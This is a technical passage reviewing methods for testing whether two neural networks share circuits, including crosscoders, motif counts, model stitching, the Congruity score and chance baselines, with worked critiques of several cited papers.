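Node similarities help because wiring alone can be ambiguous. Suppose the Dallas circuit has two branches, one from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and one from "capital" through "say a capital" to "Austin". If one network's Dallas branch is paired with the other's capital branch, every edge matches even though the paired features are unrelated. Comparing the features' activations rules out this pairing. Edges can also help when activations are ambiguous, for instance if one network has two features for Texas and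 only one of them feeds "Austin".

Huang, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Attributed Network Alignment*, calculated how much the two kinds of evidence add up to. In their model, two random graphs of n nodes have a hidden correct pairing. The weights of corresponding edges correlate at ρ, and each node has d measurements that correlate at r with those of its partner. Apart from some technical conditions, one can recover the entire pairing if

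n · log(1/(1 − ρ²)) + d · log(1/(1 − r²)) > 4 · log n

and not if the left side is clearly smaller. The result is for very large graphs, but some numbers give an idea of the scale. With 300 nodes and 100 measurements per node, the right side is about 22.8. An edge correlation of 0.2 contributes 12.2 and a measurement correlation of 0.35 contributes 13.1, so neither is enough alone but the two together are.

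The calculation assumes that a correct pairing exists, but two trained networks may not have one. An alignment method returns its best pairing even for circuits with nothing in common, and because it searches for agreement, it will find more agreement than a fixed pairing would. One way to avoid this is to pair the features using only their activations before comparing the edges. Agreement between the edges is then separate evidence that the circuits match.

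### Pairing features by their activations

The features of two separately trained SAEs have no built-in correspondence. *What, Where, and How* addresses this by starting from a fixed list of programming concepts and using them as the common basis for comparison. Most other work matches features by correlating their activations. In 2024, Lan, Torr and colleagues did this for SAE features across pairs of language models and found that the geometry of the matched sets agreed better than that of randomly paired features. In the same year, Wang, Ge and colleagues matched the features of a Pythia transformer with those of Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. They found that most features had a similar counterpart, and that Mamba has a circuit analogous to the induction circuit, except that it writes information about a token into its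 state one position late.

These feature matches cover only the nodes of a circuit. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) mentions two earlier studies that also looked at connections. Schubert and colleagues found that different image classifiers use analogous circuits to detect fine detail next to smooth texture. Bricken and colleagues found that matching features in two language models had similar weights connecting them to the output scores.

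In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) attempted an edge-by-edge comparison on a much larger scale. They trained separate transcoders for models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, extracted a circuit for each task, and paired features across models by correlating their activations. Their "transfer coefficient" is the Jaccard index of the two circuits' edges, which is the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

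It ranged from 0.38, for GPT-2 and Llama on a test of what pronouns refer to, to 0.82, for Llama-7B and Llama-70B on modular arithmetic. Uddin and colleagues suggest that mathematical computations converge to similar circuits regardless of architecture, but add that claims of universality would need much broader evidence.

Some of these scores are hard to believe given the sizes of the circuits. If each edge in one circuit can match at most one edge in the other, the Jaccard index can't be higher than the smaller number of edges divided by the larger. The table shows this limit for the circuits whose sizes Uddin and colleagues report. They don't say which GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models they used to compare families, so the last two rows use the models closest in size.

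| Models and task | Edges in each circuit | Highest possible index | Reported index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B, modular arithmetic | 3,412 and 8,923 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B, factual questions | 4,891 and 9,234 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-1.4B, modular arithmetic | 623 and 1,847 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, pronouns | 4,521 and 7,834 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

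Several edges in the larger circuit may have counted as matches for one edge in the smaller, or the comparison may have used different circuits. The paper describes the pairing too briefly to tell. It also gives a range of 52 to 82 percent for modular arithmetic in its text but 68 to 82 percent in its table.

Even without this problem, the scores would be impossible to interpret, because Uddin and colleagues report no chance level, control pair or confidence intervals. Suppose all the nodes of two circuits match and each circuit contains a random fraction p of the possible edges. The expected index is then about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 if p is 0.1 but 0.82 if p is 0.9. The paper doesn't give enough information to estimate p. Its circuit for GPT-2 Small has 49 features and 341 edges, and its formula allows edges only between neighbouring layers. If the features were spread evenly over 12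 layers, only about 180 such edges would be possible. So either the features are concentrated in a few layers, where chance overlap is high, or some edges skip layers.

Uddin and colleagues' circuits also leave out attention heads, the parts that move information between a pronoun and the noun it refers to.

Another option is to learn the pairing. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* trains a map from the importance scores of nodes in a small model to scores that pick out a working circuit in a larger one. The map might succeed by learning which nodes matter in the larger model, regardless of the small model's scores. Retraining it with the small model's scores scrambled would test this. The map also transfers scores only for nodes, so it doesn't establish that the connections correspond.

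### Counting small wiring patterns

Systems biologists often compare networks whose nodes have no obvious counterparts, such as the genes of a bacterium and those of a plant. Instead of pairing nodes, they count small patterns of connections. A motif is a pattern that occurs more often than chance would produce. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) gives the usual score for a pattern H in a graph G:

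Z = (count of H in G − average count in random graphs) / (standard deviation of the count in random graphs)

The random graphs have the same degree distribution as G, meaning the same share of nodes with each number of connections. If a pattern occurs 120 times in G and an average of 80 times in the random graphs, with a standard deviation of 10, Z is 4. According to *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), biologists first found several motifs in the gene regulation of the bacterium *E. coli* and later similar ones in yeast, plants and humans.

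An unreviewed online analysis applied this method to 99 attribution graphs from language models, with 24 to 433 nodes each. The most overrepresented pattern was the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. It was more common in all 99 graphs than in rewired versions of them, with an average Z-score of 25.7.

According to the analysis, all edges in the rewired graphs still ran from earlier to later layers, but this can't be right. The analysis also reports that patterns with two-way connections were far rarer in the real graphs than in the rewired ones (Z around −15), and graphs whose edges all run forward can't contain two-way connections. Some of the excess of feedforward loops therefore comes from the direction of computation. When edges only run forward, any three nodes that are all connected to each other form a feedforward loop, whereas with random directions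 a quarter of such triangles would be cycles.

The analysis then compared motif profiles, which are lists of Z-scores rescaled to remove the effect of graph size. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the profiles of Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.91. But the average profiles for different kinds of tasks, such as code and creative writing, had similarities of 0.90 to 0.998. This comparison is not quite fair, because averages over many graphs are naturally more alike than single graphs. However, changing only the arbitrary cut-off for weak edges in one graph gave similarities between 0.84 and 0.99, a range that includes the similarities between models.

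Identical profiles would not show that two circuits match either, because a profile contains only counts, not what the nodes are. For example, a loop that connects "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" adds one to the same count as a loop that leads from the word "bomb" to a refusal. At most, profiles can rule out a match, since two circuits with exactly the same wiring must have the same counts.

### One dictionary for both models

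Researchers can avoid pairing features after the fact by training one dictionary for both networks. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced such a dictionary under the name crosscoder. For an input x on which two networks have activations a₁ and a₂, the crosscoder computes one set of feature activities

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

and uses a separate decoder for each network to reconstruct a₁ and a₂ from f. If d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ are feature i's directions in the two decoders, training minimises

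(reconstruction error in network 1) + (reconstruction error in network 2) + Σᵢ fᵢ · (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

A shared feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. Its direction can differ between them, so there is no need to rotate one network's activations first. The relative size of d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ shows how much each network uses the feature. If d₂ᵢ is close to zero, only network 1 uses it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to Sonnet, and those specific to the base model. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, most of which were not immediately interpretable. The pair was a sensible first test because one would expect the two models to share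 most features, but they were not trained independently. A second crosscoder covered ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. Its features suggested that the early layers of all three models have much in common, as do the late layers, while the middle layers of the smallest model differ from those of the other two. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They did not run a control with an untrained network or an unrelated pair of models.

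A control matters because training one dictionary for two networks can itself encourage sharing. Suppose both networks represent a concept with a decoder direction of length 1. The penalty above is 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of activity whether the dictionary uses one shared feature or two separate ones, so it favors neither. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, it would be only √2, or about 1.41, for the shared feature. Limiting the number of active features also encourages sharing, since a shared feature takes up one place instead of two.

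Even the neutral penalty can lead to false matches if the dictionary is too small to hold every concept. Suppose a concept in network 1 is active on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a different concept in network 2 is also active on 100, of which 90 are the same inputs. A single feature for both is wrong on 20 inputs, but it leaves room in the dictionary for another concept, which may be active on 50 inputs. If every concept has strength 1, merging the first two adds at most 20 to the squared error, and including the other concept reduces it by 50.

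Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe such a bias towards shared features in the joint loss. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports a similar problem with two models trained separately from scratch, an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The three clear groups did not appear, and the paper concludes that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. It also reports that many supposedly shared features point in different, sometimes opposite, directions in the two models. This is weaker evidence, because separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so even a truly shared feature could point in different directions in each.

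Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built the sharing into the training procedure. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same 6,144 concepts. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes a batch of images, and the resulting activities have to reconstruct the activations of every model:

loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖_F

Here Zᵢ holds the concept activities that model i's encoder computes, Dⱼ is model j's decoder and Aⱼ holds model j's activations. Only model i's encoder and decoder change at that step. A concept can lower one term in the sum for each model that has it, so a concept that all the models have can lower every term.

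Thasarathan and colleagues applied this to the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and a standard vision transformer, trained on labelled photographs. The shared concepts ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and faces in crowds, and more universal concepts tended to be more important. Thasarathan and colleagues also distinguished concepts active in all three models from those active in only one or two, and found evidence that DINOv2 has features the other two lack.

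They also claim that joint training finds shared concepts that SAEs trained on single models miss. This may be because single-model SAEs are unreliable, as Paulo and Belrose's experiment with different SAE seeds suggests, or because joint training creates compromise concepts that don't exactly fit any of the models. Removing a concept's direction from each original model and checking whether the effects agree would help distinguish these explanations. All the models also see the same image, so some shared concepts may reflect what is in the image more than how the models process it. Training the same dictionary on a trained and an untrained model would show how much agreement the images produce on their own. This dictionary covers only final layers, so it can't show how one concept feeds into another.

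### Universal Circuits

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* extends joint dictionaries to circuits. Its "Universal Circuits" are cross-layer transcoders whose features span many layers of two large vision models. The abstract gives no formula for the training objective, but says it encourages the transcoders to approximate the models' computations, use few active features and preserve each model's outputs. The researchers then prune the features in each model down to a circuit for one class of image, such as rabbits, and keep the features that remain in both circuits.

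These are the few hundred shared features that produce 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. That percentage is relative, so if a full circuit were right on 80 percent of images, the shared features could be right on as few as 71 percent. For each pair of models, hundreds of other universal features remain in only one model's pruned circuit. According to the abstract, this is because the models give different weight to concepts they both have. If so, a dictionary match alone would overstate how much of a circuit two networks share.

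Pruning choices could also produce some of this difference. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined class circuits in dense and pruned vision transformers and found that the order of training alone could make the core of features shared across classes appear three times as large. Pruning the same model twice and comparing the two circuits would show how much disagreement between two models to expect from pruning alone.

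Accuracy is also a loose test of whether a circuit does what the model does. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, circuits trained on the correct labels separated their class better than the model did (90.4 percent against 82.6 percent). Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* that replacing parts of vision models with cross-layer transcoders sometimes raised accuracy. A replacement that scores higher than the original can't be computing exactly the same thing. Agreement with the model's answers, including its mistakes, is a stricter test.

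Information could also leak between the models. In Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder, both networks' activations determine how active a feature is. If only the first network recognises a rabbit, a shared feature could carry that information into the reconstruction of the second network's activations, and the second network would then seem to contain the rabbit circuit. The abstract of *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* doesn't mention how its features combine the two models' activations. Computing the features from one model at a time would prevent leakage.

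Most importantly for a claim about circuits, shared features don't guarantee shared connections. In a transcoder, the direct influence of an earlier feature i on a later feature j in network m is roughly

fᵢ · (dₘᵢ · eₘⱼ)

where dₘᵢ is the direction that feature i writes in network m and eₘⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. Suppose feature i writes the direction (1, 0) in both networks. If feature j reads (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second, i feeds j only in the first. Both features could still be active on the same images in both networks.

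A joint dictionary already pairs the features of the two networks, which removes the hard part of graph alignment and makes it easy to check whether the connections match too. One can correlate all the connection strengths in one network with those in the other, then repeat the calculation with the pairing scrambled within each layer as a baseline. The accuracy figures don't show whether the connections match, since a few shared features near the output might be enough to identify the class.

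The paper also reports transferring a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model. This goes beyond matching activations because it shows that the receiving model can use the transferred features. But a linear map between the final layers might transfer a class just as well without any common circuit in the earlier layers, so the method needs to outperform that baseline. The abstract doesn't mention a control pair, such as a trained model and an untrained one. Comparing two networks of the same design trained from different seeds would also be useful, because it would show how high the scores can go when separately trained networks are as similar as possible.

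### When a transcoder skips a step

Universal Circuits also inherit a weakness of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Because a feature can write to all later layers, a CLT can represent a multi-step computation as a single step. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that the causal steps described using such features probably differ from those in the model itself.

A group of researchers demonstrated this in a one-week project with a network whose weights they set by hand. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1, and its output is 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first neuron in the first layer computes

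ReLU(a − b − 1)

which is 1 if a = 1 and b = −1, and otherwise 0. A second neuron does the same with a and b swapped, and two more treat c and d in the same way, so each pair of neurons contributes 1 if its two inputs differ. The second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it gives 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore takes two steps.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give 1. For example, the feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1 could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other 15. As a result, the inputs lead straight to the answer in the graph.

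The lookup table describes the function correctly on the 16 inputs, but it gets the mechanism wrong. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, removing the first neuron's output changes the network's answer from 1 to 0. The CLT's graph predicts no change, because the answer in the graph doesn't depend on that neuron. The lookup table also fails on other inputs. With a = 0.5, b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network outputs 1, but the four lookup features add up to 0.5.

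The penalty can encourage such shortcuts. If it is based on the length of all a feature's output directions joined into one vector, a feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of two layers has a penalty of √2, while two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2. Adding up the lengths of the separate directions would make the two penalties equal, but in one informal trial on Qwen 3 this had little effect on how features were distributed over the layers.

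Some indirect evidence suggests that the problem occurs in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders for each layer, trained in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the answer came from CLT features in the first two layers, but with separate transcoders it came about equally from all layers. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so other differences in training could contribute. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, and separate transcoders can be unfaithful in other ways.

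Comparisons between networks risk false matches. If a second network actually computed the function above with a one-step lookup table, a CLT could draw the same graph for it as for the two-step network. Training a joint CLT would further favor this result, because one shallow set of features would work for both networks. Intervening on the original networks would distinguish them. Blocking the first layer's output from reaching the second changes the answer in the two-step network, but has no effect in a network that finishes the computation in one layer and carries the answer forward directly.

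## Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

Matching activations don't show that two networks use information in the same way. In the Dallas example, a "Texas" feature is active in both networks, but intervening to change it reveals that it affects the answer in only one.

Researchers usually use interventions to test an algorithm they have already written down. To test their two XOR procedures, for example, Méloux and colleagues had to know which intermediate values to copy from one run into another. But nobody can write down a complete algorithm for predicting the next word. Model stitching and a newer method called Congruity compare what two networks compute without requiring a written algorithm.

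### Model stitching

In model stitching, a researcher cuts two networks at a layer and connects the first part of network A (the sender) to the last part of network B (the receiver):

stitched output = B_late(W · A_early(x) + v)

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector v. If the stitched network is about as accurate as B, researchers call A and B compatible at that layer. Success shows that A's activations contain enough information for the task, and that a simple map can put that information into a form B's later layers can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that similarity requires a good map in each direction, since A could contain everything B needs and much more.

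Researchers have taken successful stitches as evidence that separately trained networks learn much the same thing. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason to doubt this. They found that late layers of one small image classifier could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the connector produced activations different from those the receiver normally gets, but with similar results.

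Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two networks were trained on unrelated tasks. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify greyscale digits. They then trained the connector on the colour patches, with each colour standing for one digit. The stitched network was 100 percent accurate at every layer tested, compared with 99 percent for the digit network on its own task.

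They also replaced the sender with clusters of random vectors, one cluster per class, and fed these through a connector into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. From the third of six connection points onward, accuracy was at least 96.6 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for the ImageNet network on real photographs.

Geometry explains these results. In a space of nine or more dimensions, a map of the form Wa + v can move ten points in general position to any ten places. If the sender's activations form a tight cluster for each of ten classes, the connector can move each cluster to a place that the receiver classifies as some class, whatever the cluster originally represented. In line with this, Smith and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they added enough noise to blur the clusters.

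A failed stitch is inconclusive too, because training may have missed a good connector. A stitched network that is more accurate than the receiver doesn't show that the sender is better, because Smith and colleagues raised a network's accuracy by stitching it to itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore uses self-stitched networks as the baseline, and finds that stitching two different vision models together still beats it by 0.7 to 5.5 percent in classification. This gain suggests that the two models contribute different information.

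One remedy, recommended in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), is to train the connector to match the receiver's own activations instead of the correct answers. But Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that this could also make networks that rely on different cues look alike. They instead used artificial training images, each made by adjusting random noise until the sender's activations were almost the same as for a real photograph. They trained the connector to reproduce the receiver's response to these artificial images. If the receiver relies on different cues from the sender, it responds differently to the artificial image and the photograph, and the connector learns a mapping that fails on real photographs.

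In one test, the sender had learned to identify the class from the colour of a single pixel, while the receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. Ordinary stitching made the two networks look similar in the deep layers, but agreement fell to chance on the artificial images. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and had no independent measure of true similarity. Their method also cannot show whether networks take the same steps, only whether they respond to the same cues. The two absolute-value networks described earlier would pass, because each keeps all the information about x and a linear map connects their hidden values.

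### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva compare algorithms by considering all the networks that could run each one. In their terms, an interpretation is a description of a circuit's variables and steps, and an implementation is any network that fits that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To measure partial agreement, the paper defines a distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the largest gap between an implementation in either set and its nearest neighbour in the other. If one set lies at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the other at 2, 3 and 7, the distance is 4, because the implementation at 7 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, at 3.

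Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate some by changing parts of a network that don't affect the task. They reason that each altered copy still implements the same interpretation because the circuit is untouched.

### The Congruity algorithm

Congruity takes two networks and repeats the following steps for n rounds:

1. Make two variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit. Call them h₁ and h₁* for the first network, and h₂ and h₂* for the second.
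2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Add 1 to the total s if h₁ is at least as close to its sibling h₁* as it is to h₂.
4. Add 1 to s if h₂ is at least as close to its sibling h₂* as it is to h₁.

The final score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

To measure the distance between two variants, the researcher fits a linear map from the first one's activations to the second one's, fits another in the opposite direction, and takes the larger error. With H₁ and H₂ as the activations of all layers joined together, the formal definition is

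d = max(min_A ‖AH₁ − H₂‖, min_B ‖H₁ − BH₂‖)

where neither A nor B may lengthen any vector.

To see how the score works, suppose each variant's activations are a point on a line, and the variants of both networks are scattered between 2 and 7.

| Round | h₁ | h₁* | h₂ | h₂* | Is h₁ closer to its sibling? | Is h₂ closer to its sibling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Yes (1 against 4) | Yes (1 against 4) |
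| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | No (4 against 1) | No (4 against 1) |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 | Yes (1 against 2) | No (5 against 2) |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | No (4 against 2) | Yes (1 against 2) |

Four of the eight answers are yes, so s/n = 4/4 = 1 and congruity is 1. A variant is as likely to be nearer to a variant of the other network as to its own sibling, so distance doesn't distinguish the two networks. Adding 100 to every position in the second network makes all eight answers yes, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

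Random variation pulls the score below 1 even for indistinguishable networks. With ten rounds and independent answers, the average would be about 0.82.

The formula can also give a perfect score to networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are all 1 apart, the second network's are all 14 apart, and every variant of one is 10 from every variant of the other. Then h₁ is always closer to its sibling and h₂ never is, so s/n and congruity are both 1, although the first network's variants form an obvious cluster. This could happen when one network has many more unused parts to alter than the other. Reporting the rate of "yes" separately for h₁ and h₂ would reveal the problem.

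### Six known solutions to one task

To calibrate the method, Sun and Toneva used the six procedures described earlier for checking whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote each procedure in a programming language that compiles into transformers. They trained 100 networks for each procedure, with two to six layers and different weights, to respond to interventions as the compiled program would. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate.

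Variants of the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four procedures that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity can therefore measure how similar two algorithms are. However, the 0.43 appears to average all 16 comparisons among the sorting procedures, including each procedure with itself. If the four self-comparisons were close to 1, different sorting procedures averaged only about 0.24.

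### Choosing a name in GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then studied pretrained language models on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found one kind of circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads produced on a sentence with the names swapped. They compared the variants on 200 sentences.

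Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other (the paper doesn't specify which is which), but only 0.13 between families. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so the high scores within families were not just due to equal size. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium had unexpectedly high congruity despite being from different families, as did Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva could not explain this, though they suggest that the heads that copy the chosen name to the output may have similar activations.

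The result fits the earlier circuit studies, but it has another possible explanation. GPT-2 and Pythia models also differ in their training text and how they represent token positions. Either difference could make activations more alike within a family than between families, regardless of which algorithm the models use. A better test would include two models from one family that solve a task differently, or models from two families that solve it the same way.

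A further experiment compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and punctuation that ends a sentence, which Sun and Toneva expected to depend mostly on grammar. A middling score like 0.48 is hard to interpret. It is higher than the average among the sorting procedures, even though predicting arbitrary text and labelling parts of speech are hardly the same algorithm.

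### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate similar activations to equivalent interpretations. They assume that the two networks' outputs differ by at most Δ, and that linear maps can convert each layer's representation into the output and back, with errors of at most δ₁ in the first network and δ₂ in the second. They also assume that the representations contain enough information to recover any differences between circuits that the researcher wants to measure.

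The first result is that the distance between two interpretations is at most the distance between the networks' representations, plus the spread of each interpretation (the largest distance between any two of its implementations), plus error terms. This upper bound requires that the first network's architecture can implement the second interpretation with similarly well-behaved representations. Under this bound, similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only if the spread is small. A loose description such as "sort the list, then check it" fits very different networks, so its spread is large and the bound is too weak to be useful.

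The second result is a lower bound, meant to show that equivalent interpretations require similar representations:

distance between interpretations ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here d is the distance between the representations, and L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change them. But Sun and Toneva prove in a lemma that, under the same assumptions, d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, so any distance satisfies the bound.

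The problem comes from assuming that a layer's representation can be recovered from the output, which implies that two networks with the same outputs have similar representations. Even the absolute-value network that adds positive and negative parts violates this assumption unless the allowed error δ is large. Its output is 3 for both x = 3 and x = −3, but its hidden values are (3, 0) and (0, 3), so any single guess based on the output is off by at least 2.1 for one of them.

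The third result concerns the steps of the algorithm. If two interpretations differ, a variant should be closer to its sibling than to a variant of the other network, unless siblings are unusually far apart or the other variant is unusually close. The formula allows any positive margin ε, and a large enough margin rules out both exceptions. The formula therefore implies that the sibling is always closer, even when the two networks have identical sets of variants and the sibling should be closer only half the time. The argument works if the interpretations are further apart than the spread of the first one's implementations, but the result omits this condition. The support for Congruity is therefore mainly experimental.

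### What the method takes for granted

Using Congruity requires knowing which parts of a network lie outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva reply that this is easier than finding the circuit, because patching can identify parts that don't matter individually. But those parts may still matter together. If two heads both supply the right name, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but a variant that alters both may fail at the task. Checking each variant's performance would catch such failures. In the GPT-2 and Pythia experiment, the circuits were already known, so Congruity only recovered a known difference.

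The variants also have to represent the range of possible implementations. This is a more serious problem, because every variant of GPT-2 small keeps the same circuit with the same weights. None resembles a network trained from another seed that runs the same algorithm with different heads. The calibration succeeded using newly trained networks as variants, so it does not show that altering unused heads in one model is enough.

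The size of the alterations can determine the score even when the circuits stay the same. Suppose two networks are 10 apart. If altering the unused heads moves each variant by about 1, siblings are always closer and congruity is 0. If it moves each variant by about 100 in a random direction, the original distance hardly matters and congruity is close to 1. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of interventions determines which interpretations the method compares. The researcher still has to decide which changes would leave the algorithm the same, even without naming it.

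Ten variants is also a small sample. Sun and Toneva give a formula for how many variants are enough to estimate the spread of an interpretation's implementations. If the implementations fall into 1,000 equally likely regions, the formula gives about 9,900 variants for 95 percent confidence. Congruity may need fewer, since it compares distances and doesn't estimate the full spread.

Finally, linear similarity has to track whether two networks use the same algorithm. With an unrestricted linear map, Congruity could fail to distinguish the two absolute-value networks, despite their different circuits. It could also wrongly separate networks that use the same algorithm, such as those that do clock addition at different frequencies. Sun and Toneva note that their framework also allows more complex comparisons. A map flexible enough to translate between frequencies would correct the second error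 but make it easier to match networks that take different steps.

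## Scoring a match against chance

Interpreting a similarity score requires knowing what unrelated networks would score. For example, a Jaccard index of 0.3 between two circuits is good evidence of shared structure if unrelated circuits of the same size usually score 0.05, but it is no evidence if they usually score 0.3. A null model provides this baseline by removing the supposed shared structure and scoring what remains in the same way.

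### How searching for a match raises the score

For example, two networks might have three hidden units each. Every unit connects to one of three inputs, chosen at random, so any agreement between the networks is accidental. A connection counts as shared if two paired units connect to the same input.

If the researcher fixes the pairing in advance, each pair agrees with probability 1/3. The expected number of shared connections is 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the chance of a perfect match is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 3.7 percent.

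Now suppose the researcher looks for the pairing that gives the most shared connections. If a units in the first network and b units in the second connect to a given input, the best pairing shares min(a, b) connections at that input. The number a is at least 1 with probability 19/27, at least 2 with probability 7/27, and 3 with probability 1/27. The same goes for b. The smaller of the two numbers reaches a given value only if both do, and its average is the sum of the probabilities that it reaches 1, 2 and 3:

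E[min(a, b)] = (19² + 7² + 1²) / 27² = 411/729

Adding up the three inputs gives 3 × 411/729 = 411/243, or about 1.69 shared connections.

A perfect match now only requires both networks to have the same number of units at each input. A network's units can connect in 27 equally likely ways. Three of these put all the units on one input, and each gives a different set of numbers. Eighteen put two units on one input and one on another, which gives six sets of numbers with three ways to produce each. The last six use every input once, and all give the same numbers. The chance that two networks agree is therefore

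(3 × 1² + 6 × 3² + 1 × 6²) / 27² = 93/729

or 12.8 percent.

| Shared connections | Fixed pairing | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 32.1% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 12.8% |

Suppose a researcher searches for the best pairing, finds a perfect match and looks up its probability in the column for fixed pairings. The result would appear significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the correct probability is more than 10 percent. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to repeat the search inside the null model, finding the best pairing for every pair of random networks. The same applies to anything else the researcher chooses by looking at the score, such as the layer, the rotation or the size of the circuit.

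Pairing the units on other evidence avoids the problem only if that evidence is independent of the connections. Activations would not be independent in this example, because units that connect to the same input have the same activations.

### Wide layers and many layers

Larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines this problem in the evidence for that hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

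The first problem is width. Suppose a researcher records two sets of activations on n inputs, with d_x coordinates in one network and d_y in the other. All the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any coordinate of one network and any coordinate of the other is zero, but the covariance measured on n inputs is not exactly zero. Its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x · d_y such covariances, so their squares add up to an expected total of

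d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

CKA, which Bali and colleagues used to compare residual streams, divides this total by a measure of the size of each network's own covariances. Two unrelated networks with d coordinates each and normally distributed activations get a CKA of roughly d/(n + d) on n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 coordinates and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer than d directions, which lowers this baseline, so researchers have to estimate the baseline for each pair of networks.

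Width also inflates the score when two networks do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of coordinates grows, CKA approaches 1 however weak the shared signal is. In a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs, the activations for any two inputs are almost perpendicular. Each input then seems to resemble only itself in both networks, and CKA counts this common pattern as similarity.

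Counting shared neighbours is much less sensitive to width. For each of n inputs, the researcher finds the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculates what fraction of these neighbours the two networks share. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 1 percent, whatever the width.

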